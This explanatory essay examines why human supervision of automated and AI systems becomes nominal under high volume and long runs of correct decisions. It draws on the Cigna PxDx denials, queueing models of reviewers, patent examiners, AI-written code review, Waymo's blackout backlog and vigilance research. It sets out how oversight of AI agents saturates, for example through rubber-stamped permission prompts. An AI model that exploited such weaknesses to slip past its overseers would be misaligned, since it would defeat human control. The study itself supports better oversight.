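# Human supervision of automated systems: overload by volume and the sudden return of control

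## What it takes to supervise an automated system

In human supervision of an automated system, a machine or program makes decisions or carries out actions while a person checks them and can correct or stop them. Airlines, hospitals and insurers rely on it, as do companies that deploy AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks of many steps largely on their own. Regulators and the public often accept automation only if a person supervises it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied for decades whether people can do this job.

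The American health insurer Cigna is a well-documented but disputed example. Its PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) system compares the treatment on a claim with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepts as grounds for paying for it. If the two do not match, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna who nominally decides whether to deny it. Drawing on internal records and interviews with former employees, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former doctor said that it took ten seconds to process fifty claims.

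Cigna rejects this account, saying that PxDx is simple code-matching that uses no artificial intelligence, and that medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match. The company also says that a physician reviews each of these claims individually and receives no more than 50 at a time, according to Becker's in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. In a lawsuit brought by patients, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California repeated the 1.2-second figure only as an allegation, and found that the claims of three of the six plaintiffs had never gone through PxDx (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Courthouse News reported that the judge let other parts of the case proceed because Cigna's own requirements called for a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. In October 2026, the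 plaintiffs asked for a class of 3 million members, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

Both accounts put a doctor between the software and the denial, but they differ over whether the doctor's supervision was nominal or effective. Supervision is nominal when an organisation assigns a person to check or override a system but the person lacks the time, information, skill or authority to do so. It is effective when the person can reliably notice a serious error, understand it and change the outcome in time. On ProPublica's figures the review was nominal, and would have been even if every denial had been correct. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The natural comparison is with the same system running unsupervised, so we can learn little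 about the supervisor from a low error rate alone, since the software may have been right without help.

### Forms of supervision

Some systems need a person's approval before each action. An AI coding agent may pause for the user's consent before deleting a file or running a command, much as a Cigna denial requires a signature. The appeal is that nothing happens without a human decision, but the number of decisions grows with the number of actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who approve one prompt after another to keep the agent going.

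Under monitoring, the system acts unless someone stops it. Control room operators at chemical plants and pilots flying on autopilot both work this way. A supervisor who looks away for a minute has in effect approved everything the system did in that minute.

People can also review decisions afterwards, through audits, appeals or statistics on many past cases. In Gaube and colleagues' radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on a single patient, while a clinical safety officer looks for patterns over many reports and a committee may restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. The later reviewers can see a drift in performance that no single scan would show, but they act too late to help a patient whom an earlier error has already harmed. They also depend on cases reaching them. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx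 denial. ProPublica followed one who did, a physician with a $350 bill for a vitamin D test. An outside reviewer found in his favour seven months after the test.

In both monitoring and approval, control can pass from the machine to a person, and it matters who starts the transfer. A takeover occurs whenever a person assumes control, either on their own initiative or when the system prompts them. A worker who sees that a factory robot is about to injure a colleague and hits the stop button has taken over unprompted. In a handback, the system returns control or a decision to a person. For example, a driving system may return control when it reaches a road it cannot handle, and a classifier may decide the clear cases and pass the rest to a person.

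To take over on their own initiative, a person must first notice that something is wrong. When the system hands back control, the person does not have to notice the problem, provided the system can detect its own limits. But the system determines the timing, and the person may not be ready. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction between error detection, where the overseer must identify bad behaviour and decide whether to override it, and handover, where the overseer needs enough awareness of the situation to receive control safely.

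### Conditions for effective supervision

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) derive the requirements from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. To avert a risk reliably, a supervisor must have an action available that would avert it (causal power), know that the risk is there and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to choose that action and carry it through (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions). They hold that a supervisor is effective if and only if all four conditions are met.

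For Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so they equate effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A nominal supervisor who had no means of knowing that a decision was wrong is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if they signed it. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal definition. Gaube and colleagues describe an "illusion of human control" when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

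Gaube and colleagues turn the conditions into questions about whether, in a particular workplace, the relevant information is available, overseers can detect it and interpret it correctly, they have the permission, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention is feasible at that moment. In everyday terms, the two papers' conditions are that overseers have information, time, competence, authority and motivation. A serious gap in any of these can make supervision nominal.

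A supervisor needs enough information to judge each case. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims routed for denial lacked details as basic as the patient's race and gender. Giving such a doctor a full hour per claim would hardly change the result, because someone who sees only the codes can confirm only that they do not match, which the software had already established.

A supervisor can have all the necessary information and still lack the time to use it. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had the model solutions, the students' answers and the points awarded, but only 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found the approach ineffective and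 frustrating. This is qualitative evidence from four small groups, but it shows how a conscientious person may respond to an impossible quota. Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure as weakening the other conditions. A supervisor with only a few seconds to react to a warning may not find out what is wrong, and one with only a split second to override the system has no real power over it.

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because, they argue, a competent person is one who knows what to do and can do it, and the other conditions already cover both. Competence still deserves separate mention, because an organisation can supply the data and the time but assign the wrong person. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced software developer who uses an agent to write code in a programming language new to them. The developer knows what good software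 looks like in general, but may rely too much on the agent for work just outside the area where their judgement is sound.

Supervisors lack real authority when they have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objections that everyone in the office ignores by default. The lack of real options may also affect how people see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone-oversight study in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had such a choice. These self-reports do not show that the participants without a meaningful choice supervised any worse.

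Reporting rules can weaken a reviewer's motivation to intervene. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers who must file a report after each override, but not after an approval, may let a doubtful output stand because they lack a good explanation for overriding it. Targets can have the same effect. According to ProPublica, Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Sterz and colleagues list self-control separately from motivation because a willing overseer may still be unable to keep paying attention. Their example is the overseer of a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help but wander.

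The list is more useful for identifying nominal supervision than for confirming that supervision is effective. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" power and knowledge and "fitting" intentions. They deliberately keep these terms vague because how much is enough depends on the job. A stop button may be enough for a factory robot but useless for a university admissions tool. If a condition is plainly missing, supervision is not effective, but a supervisor who seems to meet every condition may still miss errors, so effectiveness can be confirmed only by measuring what the supervisor catches.

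### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The conditions can also deteriorate after an organisation has met them. The classic account of how this happens is *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), which is about industrial process plants and includes some examples from the flight deck. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe an irony in her sense as a solution that makes a problem bigger instead of smaller.

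Her argument starts with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much of the work as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. These tasks consist of monitoring the automatic system and, when it fails, either taking over or calling someone more experienced to do so.

Taking over requires manual skill. Experienced plant operators bring a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and oscillate around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the finer points of timing, so an expert who has spent a long time watching the automation may have become a beginner again. An operator who has to take over also needs more skill than usual and a lighter workload, because something is probably wrong with the process.

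Supervision also requires two kinds of knowledge, according to Bainbridge. The first is long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves, which operators develop through use and feedback and recall less easily the less often they need it. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. The second is a picture of what the process is doing now. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up this picture. An operator who must act at once on a failing process has no time to do this and has to decide on minimal information.

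Bainbridge called the task of monitoring an automated system impossible. In the vigilance experiments Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. An alarm can replace this watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. A deeper problem is that when a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Yet if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should decide which outputs to accept.

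She concluded that the most successful automated systems, the ones that rarely need anybody, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Scattered studies and industrial experience support this argument, but how strongly it applies depends on circumstances that Bainbridge named. Operators who deal with frequent alarms all day get plenty of practice. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant can shut down automatically and nobody has to take over in a hurry. She also thought people were impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. Her ironies apply most strongly where failures are rare, events move fast and the process cannot stop, as with an aircraft in the air.

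Mitchell and colleagues argue in their position paper that the same irony now applies to AI agents, and that in effect "oversight degrades the overseer". The resemblance is partial, because Bainbridge's operator watches a panel on which almost nothing happens, whereas the user of an agent may face more plans, tool calls and permission requests than anyone could read in full. But both can end up in a similar position, having neither done the work nor followed it closely.

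This leads to two testable claims. The first is that volume alone can make supervision nominal. Past a certain number of decisions or amount of data, a willing and competent person with full authority stops catching serious errors. This claim would be wrong, or at least much weaker, if reviewers could reliably pick out the few cases that matter and let the rest go. The second is that a person who has supervised only nominally is poorly prepared to take back control, because they have lost track of what the system is doing and, over a longer period, the skill to do its work. It would count against this claim if supervisors who had done little more than click "approve" performed about as well after a sudden handback as people who had been doing the task all along.

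## When decisions arrive faster than people can review them

The claim that volume alone can make supervision nominal starts from simple arithmetic. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on the review of AI-assisted submissions such as patent applications and court filings, writes the limit as

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of decisions that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the total reviewer time available. The team's review capacity, C/L, is the number of decisions it can check properly in that period.

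Suppose an office has four reviewers with six usable hours a day each, or 1,440 minutes in total. If 240 cases arrive in a day, each can have six minutes. If new software raises the number to 2,400, each can have 36 seconds. The reviewers have the same skill, willingness and authority as before, but if a proper check takes six minutes, they can now properly check only a tenth of the cases. They can check everything more briefly, let some cases through unchecked, or leave cases waiting.

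Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The inequality is little more than simple accounting, and most of the disagreement is about L, because people differ over how thorough a check needs to be. Naito divides L into working out what kind of statement an output contains, judging whether it is right, and acting on that judgement, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. He argues that a more accurate AI system may reduce the time spent on judging, but that every accepted output still creates follow-up work, so the total may not fall.

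### Waiting times and escaped errors

The constraint compares totals and leaves out timing. Cases rarely arrive in an even stream, and a reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save that time for the cases that arrive at three. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to teams that review AI output. They start from utilisation, written ρ, which is the incoming work as a share of the work the team can do. If cases arrive at random, the average wait before anyone starts on a case is

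ρ/(1 − ρ) × variability factor × average handling time

The variability factor grows when some cases take much longer than others. It equals 1 when the standard deviation of the case times equals their average. The handling time is the time that the whole team, treated as a single fast worker, needs for an average case. In the four-person office with six-minute cases, this is a minute and a half. With a variability factor of 1, the formula gives these waits:

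| Cases per day | Utilisation (ρ) | ρ/(1 − ρ) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.80 | 4 | 6 minutes |
| 228 | 0.95 | 19 | 29 minutes |
| 238 | 0.99 | 99 | about 2½ hours |

Between the last two rows, the work grows by about 4% and the wait becomes five times as long. At 240 cases, utilisation reaches 1 and the backlog in the model grows without limit, even though V × L ≤ C still holds. These are long-run averages, so a team could get through a single day at 99% without such waits, but it could not do so for months. A team that faces irregular arrivals therefore needs some spare time.

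Reviewers can shorten the queue by spending less time on each case, but they will then miss more errors. Bartolucci and Vivo write the probability that an error remains after a review of length r as

p(r) = p∞ + (p0 − p∞)e^(−κr)

Here p0 is the probability that a case contains an error before anyone reviews it, p∞ is the part of p0 that no amount of review removes, and κ measures how quickly the reviewer finds the rest. The reviewer finds fewer errors in each extra minute than in the one before.

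Suppose that 5% of cases contain an error (p0 = 0.05), that 0.5% would still contain one after unlimited review (p∞ = 0.005), and that κ is 0.5 per minute. With six minutes per case, about 2 errors a day escape among 240 cases. With 36 seconds per case, about 92 a day escape among 2,400 cases, which is roughly fifty times as many errors from ten times as many cases.

The reviewers now find only 23% of the errors, down from 86%, but the office's records might still look encouraging because the number caught each day has risen from about 10 to 28. Naito makes the related point that institutions adjust to the errors they observe, while the undetected ones increase with volume.

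The formula probably overstates how many errors very short reviews catch, because it treats the first seconds as the most productive. A reviewer first has to open the file and work out what it is about. If that takes 30 seconds, a 36-second review leaves six seconds for checking, and by the same formula about 115 of the day's 120 errors go unnoticed.

### Why a rational reviewer checks less in a busy queue

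Reviewers can spend more time on some drafts than on others. Bartolucci and Vivo imagine an experienced reviewer who glances at each AI draft and estimates the probability that it contains an error. Vague citations, missing calculations or an unusual request would raise the estimate. Checking a draft reduces the expected loss from an error but delays every case behind it in the queue.

Let K be the loss that an escaped error causes and θ the cost of a unit of reviewer time. This cost rises as the queue gets longer, because each minute of review then holds up more work. The first moment of checking reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ and costs θ. It is worth starting only if π is above the threshold

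π* = θ/(κK)

The reviewer passes drafts below the threshold unread. Drafts above it get some attention, but less than they would get in a quiet period.

Bartolucci and Vivo work through an example in which risky drafts become more common. More drafts then deserve a check, so the queue lengthens and reviewer time becomes scarcer. The chance of error needed to trigger a review rises from about 11% to about 33%. A reviewer who would once have examined a draft with a 30% chance of error now lets it through, even though such drafts are arriving more often. The same could happen wherever busy periods, such as the end of a financial quarter, also bring harder cases. The model produces this result without fatigue or declining attention, which would make the problem worse.

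These results come from a model, not from measurements. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, and they assume that the reviewer has a fair idea of which drafts are risky. If real reviewers can judge risk that well, passing the safe drafts unread is a sensible use of scarce time, and choosing the right cases for review is a possible remedy. But if serious errors look routine, the reviewer will pass them too. The model also assumes that the reviewer counts the whole loss from an error. A company that leaves part of the loss to its customers would use a lower K, and so a higher threshold.

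### When reviewers have less time for each case

Good evidence that reviewers decide differently when they have less time comes from the U.S. Patent Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) studied 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onwards and decided by July 2012. They used the office's rule that examiners should spend 10 to 15% less time on an application each time they move up a pay grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application and one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

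Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions across grades. Grant rates rose with each promotion. At GS-14, when examiners had about half their original time, they granted patents 9 to 19 percentage points more often than at GS-7, depending on how the analysis separated promotion from experience. Examiners with less time also did less of their own searching for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take a long time because the examiner often has to combine several earlier documents. The additional patents appeared weaker, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

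Time pressure led patent examiners to grant more applications rather than refuse more, because the law presumes that an application qualifies and an examiner who cannot give a reason to refuse it must grant it. Overloaded reviewers elsewhere may also favor whichever outcome takes the least work to justify.

Besides changing the time allowance, the last two promotions let examiners sign off some or all of their own decisions, and the loss of a second reader could by itself raise grant rates. But rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which did not give examiners this right. The pattern is not well explained by examiners growing more lenient over their careers either, because they granted slightly fewer patents in their fifth or sixth year at GS-14 than in their first. Supervisors assign most applications at random within a technical unit, so senior examiners were probably not getting easier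 cases.

Frakes and Wasserman could not check directly whether the extra grants were mistakes. They assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average. The examiners judged applications from people and companies and had hours for each one. The study is therefore evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its size when someone has seconds to approve a machine's output. A peer-reviewed version, Frakes and Wasserman (2017), later appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

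At Cigna, where software flagged claims and doctors signed the denials, refusing payment was the easy outcome. According to an internal scorecard that ProPublica reviewed, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If the doctor had worked on nothing else for eight hours a day over those roughly 40 working days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds on average. This estimate does not rely on the disputed average of 1.2 seconds, but it does depend on reading the scorecard correctly. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the scorecard's figures were total denials, and Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

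In court, Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna (2023) said in a press release that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically pays the vast majority of the claims it reviews, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of the company's total claims. The company also said that the review happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a denied service.

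The two sides in effect disagree about L. If the doctor only has to confirm the mismatch the software found, a few seconds may be enough, though the signature then adds no protection. If the doctor has to decide whether a particular patient needed the test, someone must open the file. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the design of PxDx, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. At ten minutes per claim, the 300,000 denials that ProPublica counted would have taken 50,000 hours, or full-time work for more than 150 doctors over the two months.

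At Cigna, however, fast reviews came first and led to the high volume of denials, rather than a backlog forcing reviewers to speed up. ProPublica's sources said that an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014, the company was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review when it considered adding the test to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Denying small claims on this scale made financial sense only because each denial took so little of a doctor's time.

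### When output doubles

Software companies are a better place to observe reviewers whose workload is growing. Developers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before someone merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

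The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Both V and L had probably increased.

In their data, He and colleagues did not find the collapse in quality that a simple account of overload would predict. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. AI-authored changes also did not seem to lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks, as far as the fairly coarse data could show.

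Human review did not keep up, though. These are He and colleagues' figures for the whole period:

| Share of pull requests | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| With human approval but no comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| With an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. If a written comment is a fair sign of close reading, each person's capacity for close reading hardly changed, and the extra work was handled through quick approvals and software.

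Quality may have held up because the automated reviewers caught the errors, or because most of the code was already sound. Some damage may also not be visible yet, since reversals and quick fixes do not reveal undiscovered defects or code that becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They also found some evidence against careless approval. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The findings come from one company, which had no limit on its spending on AI tools and unusually favourable conditions for using them.

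Studies of public code repositories show a similar gap between how often people review code and how closely they review it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People kept reviewing about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. But between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for pull requests that used AI and to 46% for the others. Longer and more repetitive code could explain part of the fall, because it gives reviewers less to say about each line.

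Review coverage can also recover. In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined, the share of agent-written pull requests merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the figure of about 14% for human-written ones. Among projects that skipped reviews, the unreviewed share was 69% for agents' changes to tests and 25% for their bug fixes, so these teams seem to have chosen which changes to review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones. In contrast, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most of the open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. High volume clearly does not force teams to give up reviewing, but it is much less certain that they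 can keep reading each line as closely.

### When every car asks at once

A team with enough time on an average day can still fail when demand peaks. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its height and turned off traffic lights at major junctions (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the driving software sometimes hands part of the decision back to a person by requesting confirmation that it has made the safest choice.

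These requests go to remote workers in what Waymo calls fleet response. They answer questions from the driving software, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Their answers are advice, and the software does the driving.

Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the power cut produced a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, which led to a backlog, and some replies came late enough to add to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. According to a summary of a later hearing by the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also slowed its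 answers on the hotline for police and fire crews. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company eventually instructed its cars to pull over and park.

Bartolucci and Vivo's basic formula assumes that cases arrive independently of one another, but a power cut gives every car the same problem at the same time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Ten staff can handle this and are busy 83% of the time. If a power cut makes every car send six requests an hour, the staff can answer only 1,200 of the 6,000, leaving 4,800 waiting after one hour. Once power returns and requests fall to their normal rate, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 200 an hour. Clearing it would take a full day if every old request still needed an answer.

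The work itself may also get harder during a surge. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Remote staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Overload led the patent examiners to check less thoroughly, while it made Waymo's staff slower to respond. A late answer can do harm even when it is correct. Unlike a pull request, which can wait a few days, a car stopped in the middle of a junction blocks traffic until it gets an answer.

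### Whether hiring or faster tools solve the problem

The obvious remedy is to employ more reviewers. In the imaginary office, forty people could give each of the 2,400 cases six minutes. Frakes and Wasserman's results suggest that extra time would change real decisions too. They estimate that the Patent Office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as many hours as examiners at GS-7. Naito accepts that adding capacity may be enough where an institution controls its own caseload. His example is AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, since the number of diagnoses depends on the number of patients.

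Hiring works less well where anyone can easily submit more work. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and Naito cites trade press reports that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. An office can hardly train new examiners that quickly. Naito also calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays the same, doubling capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains.

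These figures depend on growth continuing at the same rate every year, which few things do for long. By Naito's own mathematics, the overload never comes if capacity compounds at least as fast as the load. His argument is strongest as a warning against treating a single round of hiring as a permanent solution. In a later proposal for The Hamilton Project (2023), Frakes and Wasserman combined more time for examiners with higher examination fees and limits on repeat applications, rather than relying on hiring alone.

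Hiring enough people to handle sudden peaks is expensive. The imaginary taxi company would need at least 50 people to answer 6,000 requests an hour but would have work for about eight of them on a normal day. AI agents might produce such peaks without any power cut. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report written for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one concern about agents that interact with one another.

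Faster tools can help, but how quickly they produce a first draft is a poor guide to how much they help. Bartolucci and Vivo count the total human time a task takes when an AI system drafts it, including the review and the expected time spent repairing errors that the review misses. Using AI reduces the team's workload only if this total is less than the time a person would need to do the task from scratch.

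In one example, a task takes an hour to do manually. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later takes a little over two hours to repair. The AI route therefore averages 51 minutes per task, nine fewer than manual work. If the team had 10% more manual work than it could handle, it would have to send at least 61% of its tasks through the AI route to stop the backlog from growing. If it had 20% too much, even sending every task that way would not be enough. The AI route can also lengthen waits when the team is not overloaded. With the team busy half the time, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, because an occasional long repair delays other tasks.

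Tools can also speed up review. In the imaginary office, software that let reviewers find errors ten times as fast would make a 36-second check as good as the old six-minute one. But with ten times as many cases, reviewers would still miss about 17 errors a day, up from 2.

The company that He and colleagues studied went further and let programs do much of the reviewing. Naito objects that someone then has to verify the reviewing program. This objection is weaker when people regularly test the program on a sample of cases, which takes far less time than reviewing everything. But these people are supervising the automated reviewer, and most individual changes still pass without a human looking at them closely.

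Waymo responded to the power cut by having its cars request confirmation less often. The Reuters story reported that the confirmation process dated from the company's early deployment and that Waymo was adapting it to the present size of its fleet. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage chaos* (2025) explained that a software update gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can act more decisively and avoid overwhelming the remote staff. With fewer requests, the staff are more likely to answer the remaining ones in time. But the cars also handle more of the dark junctions without confirmation, and any mistake that a check would have caught there will now go through.

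## Why reviewers miss errors in long runs of correct decisions

Reviewers who have enough time for every case can still miss a serious error when almost all the cases before it were correct. At least five effects can cause this, and people often merge them under one name, such as fatigue or complacency:

- Vigilance decrement: people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch.
- Habituation: people respond less and less to a prompt or alarm that keeps repeating.
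- Low-prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.
- Complacency: people check a system less because it has usually been right.
- Automation bias: people follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

The effects need different remedies. A rest may help a reviewer whose attention has declined over a long shift, but a reviewer who trusts the software because it has been right for months will have no more reason to check it after a rest.

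### Keeping watch for a long time

Research on vigilance, the ability to monitor for rare but important signals, began with British radar operators in the Second World War. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, recounts that the operators missed more of the blips that indicated German submarines the longer they were on watch. This happened even though they had extensive training and strong reasons to do well.

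The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory with his Clock Test, published in 1948. An observer watched a pointer move around a plain white dial, one step per second, and had to report when it jumped two steps at once. According to Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the pointer made 12 of these jumps in 20 minutes, or 1% of the steps.

Observers' accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and then declined more slowly. Observers who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered fully. In another version of the experiment, a phone call after an hour encouraged observers to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Telling observers beforehand to expect more signals at a certain time had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the phone call as an interruption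 and add that feedback on performance also helped, whereas urging people to be especially attentive did not.

An observer may miss a signal because they have become less able to distinguish signals from everything else, or because they now want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by also counting false alarms. It measures the ability to distinguish, called sensitivity, as

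d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of signals that the observer reports, F is the share of non-signals that they report by mistake, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a radar operator starts the watch by reporting 80% of submarines and 10% of harmless echoes, which gives a d′ of 2.1. If these figures later fall to 60% and 3%, d′ is still 2.1. The operator can tell submarines from harmless echoes as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting. If false alarms had stayed at 10%, d′ would have dropped to 1.5.

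Two of the first studies to use this method, both from 1963, had conflicting results. Broadbent and Gregory found that observers became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that they lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate discuss pace as a possible reason. Mackworth and Taylor's observers responded every five seconds, and Broadbent and Gregory's about once a minute or less. Observers may also look away or daydream for part of the watch, which reduces both hits and false alarms and is hard to distinguish from greater caution or lost sensitivity. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues report in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) that the latest studies support caution and lapses of attention more consistently than a loss of sensitivity.

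*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline in performance, although they were far from perfect throughout. The Clock Test resembles monitoring more than approval, because a double jump is over in a second, whereas an insurance claim or a command stays on the screen until the reviewer decides.

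### Looking for something that is almost never there

Breast screening resembles the approval of individual cases more closely than vigilance experiments do. Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, and radiologists can study each image for as long as they choose. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this self-paced viewing with vigilance experiments, in which the signal soon disappears.

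In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues studied how the rarity of targets affects detection in an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 1,000 bags, that would mean missing 35 of 500 targets when they are common and 3 of 10 when they are rare. Fewer targets are missed in total when they are rare, but each is about four times as likely to be missed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to this effect.

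When targets are rare, searchers may give up sooner, require more evidence before they call something a target, or look less often at items that share a target's features. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tried to separate these mechanisms. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among shapes resembling an L, with a T present on 10% of trials. The experimenters then mixed in 50 trials on which a T was much more common, and showed the students afterwards where it had been. The students then found more Ts on the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare.

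The students also took longer to decide that no T was present, 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8, which could mean they were searching more thoroughly. But when Becker and colleagues tracked people's eyes in a later experiment, the extra trials led people to look more at items that resembled the targets they had recently seen most often, not to inspect more items overall. Another experiment suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. The improvement was mostly limited to targets like the ones in the extra trials, so a reviewer who expects one kind of error may search attentively and still overlook another.

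*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes another mechanism that sometimes contributes to missed errors, a bias in the movement itself. After answering "no target" many times in a row, people may press the key before they have finished looking. Users who approve commands with the same key each time could fall into a similar habit.

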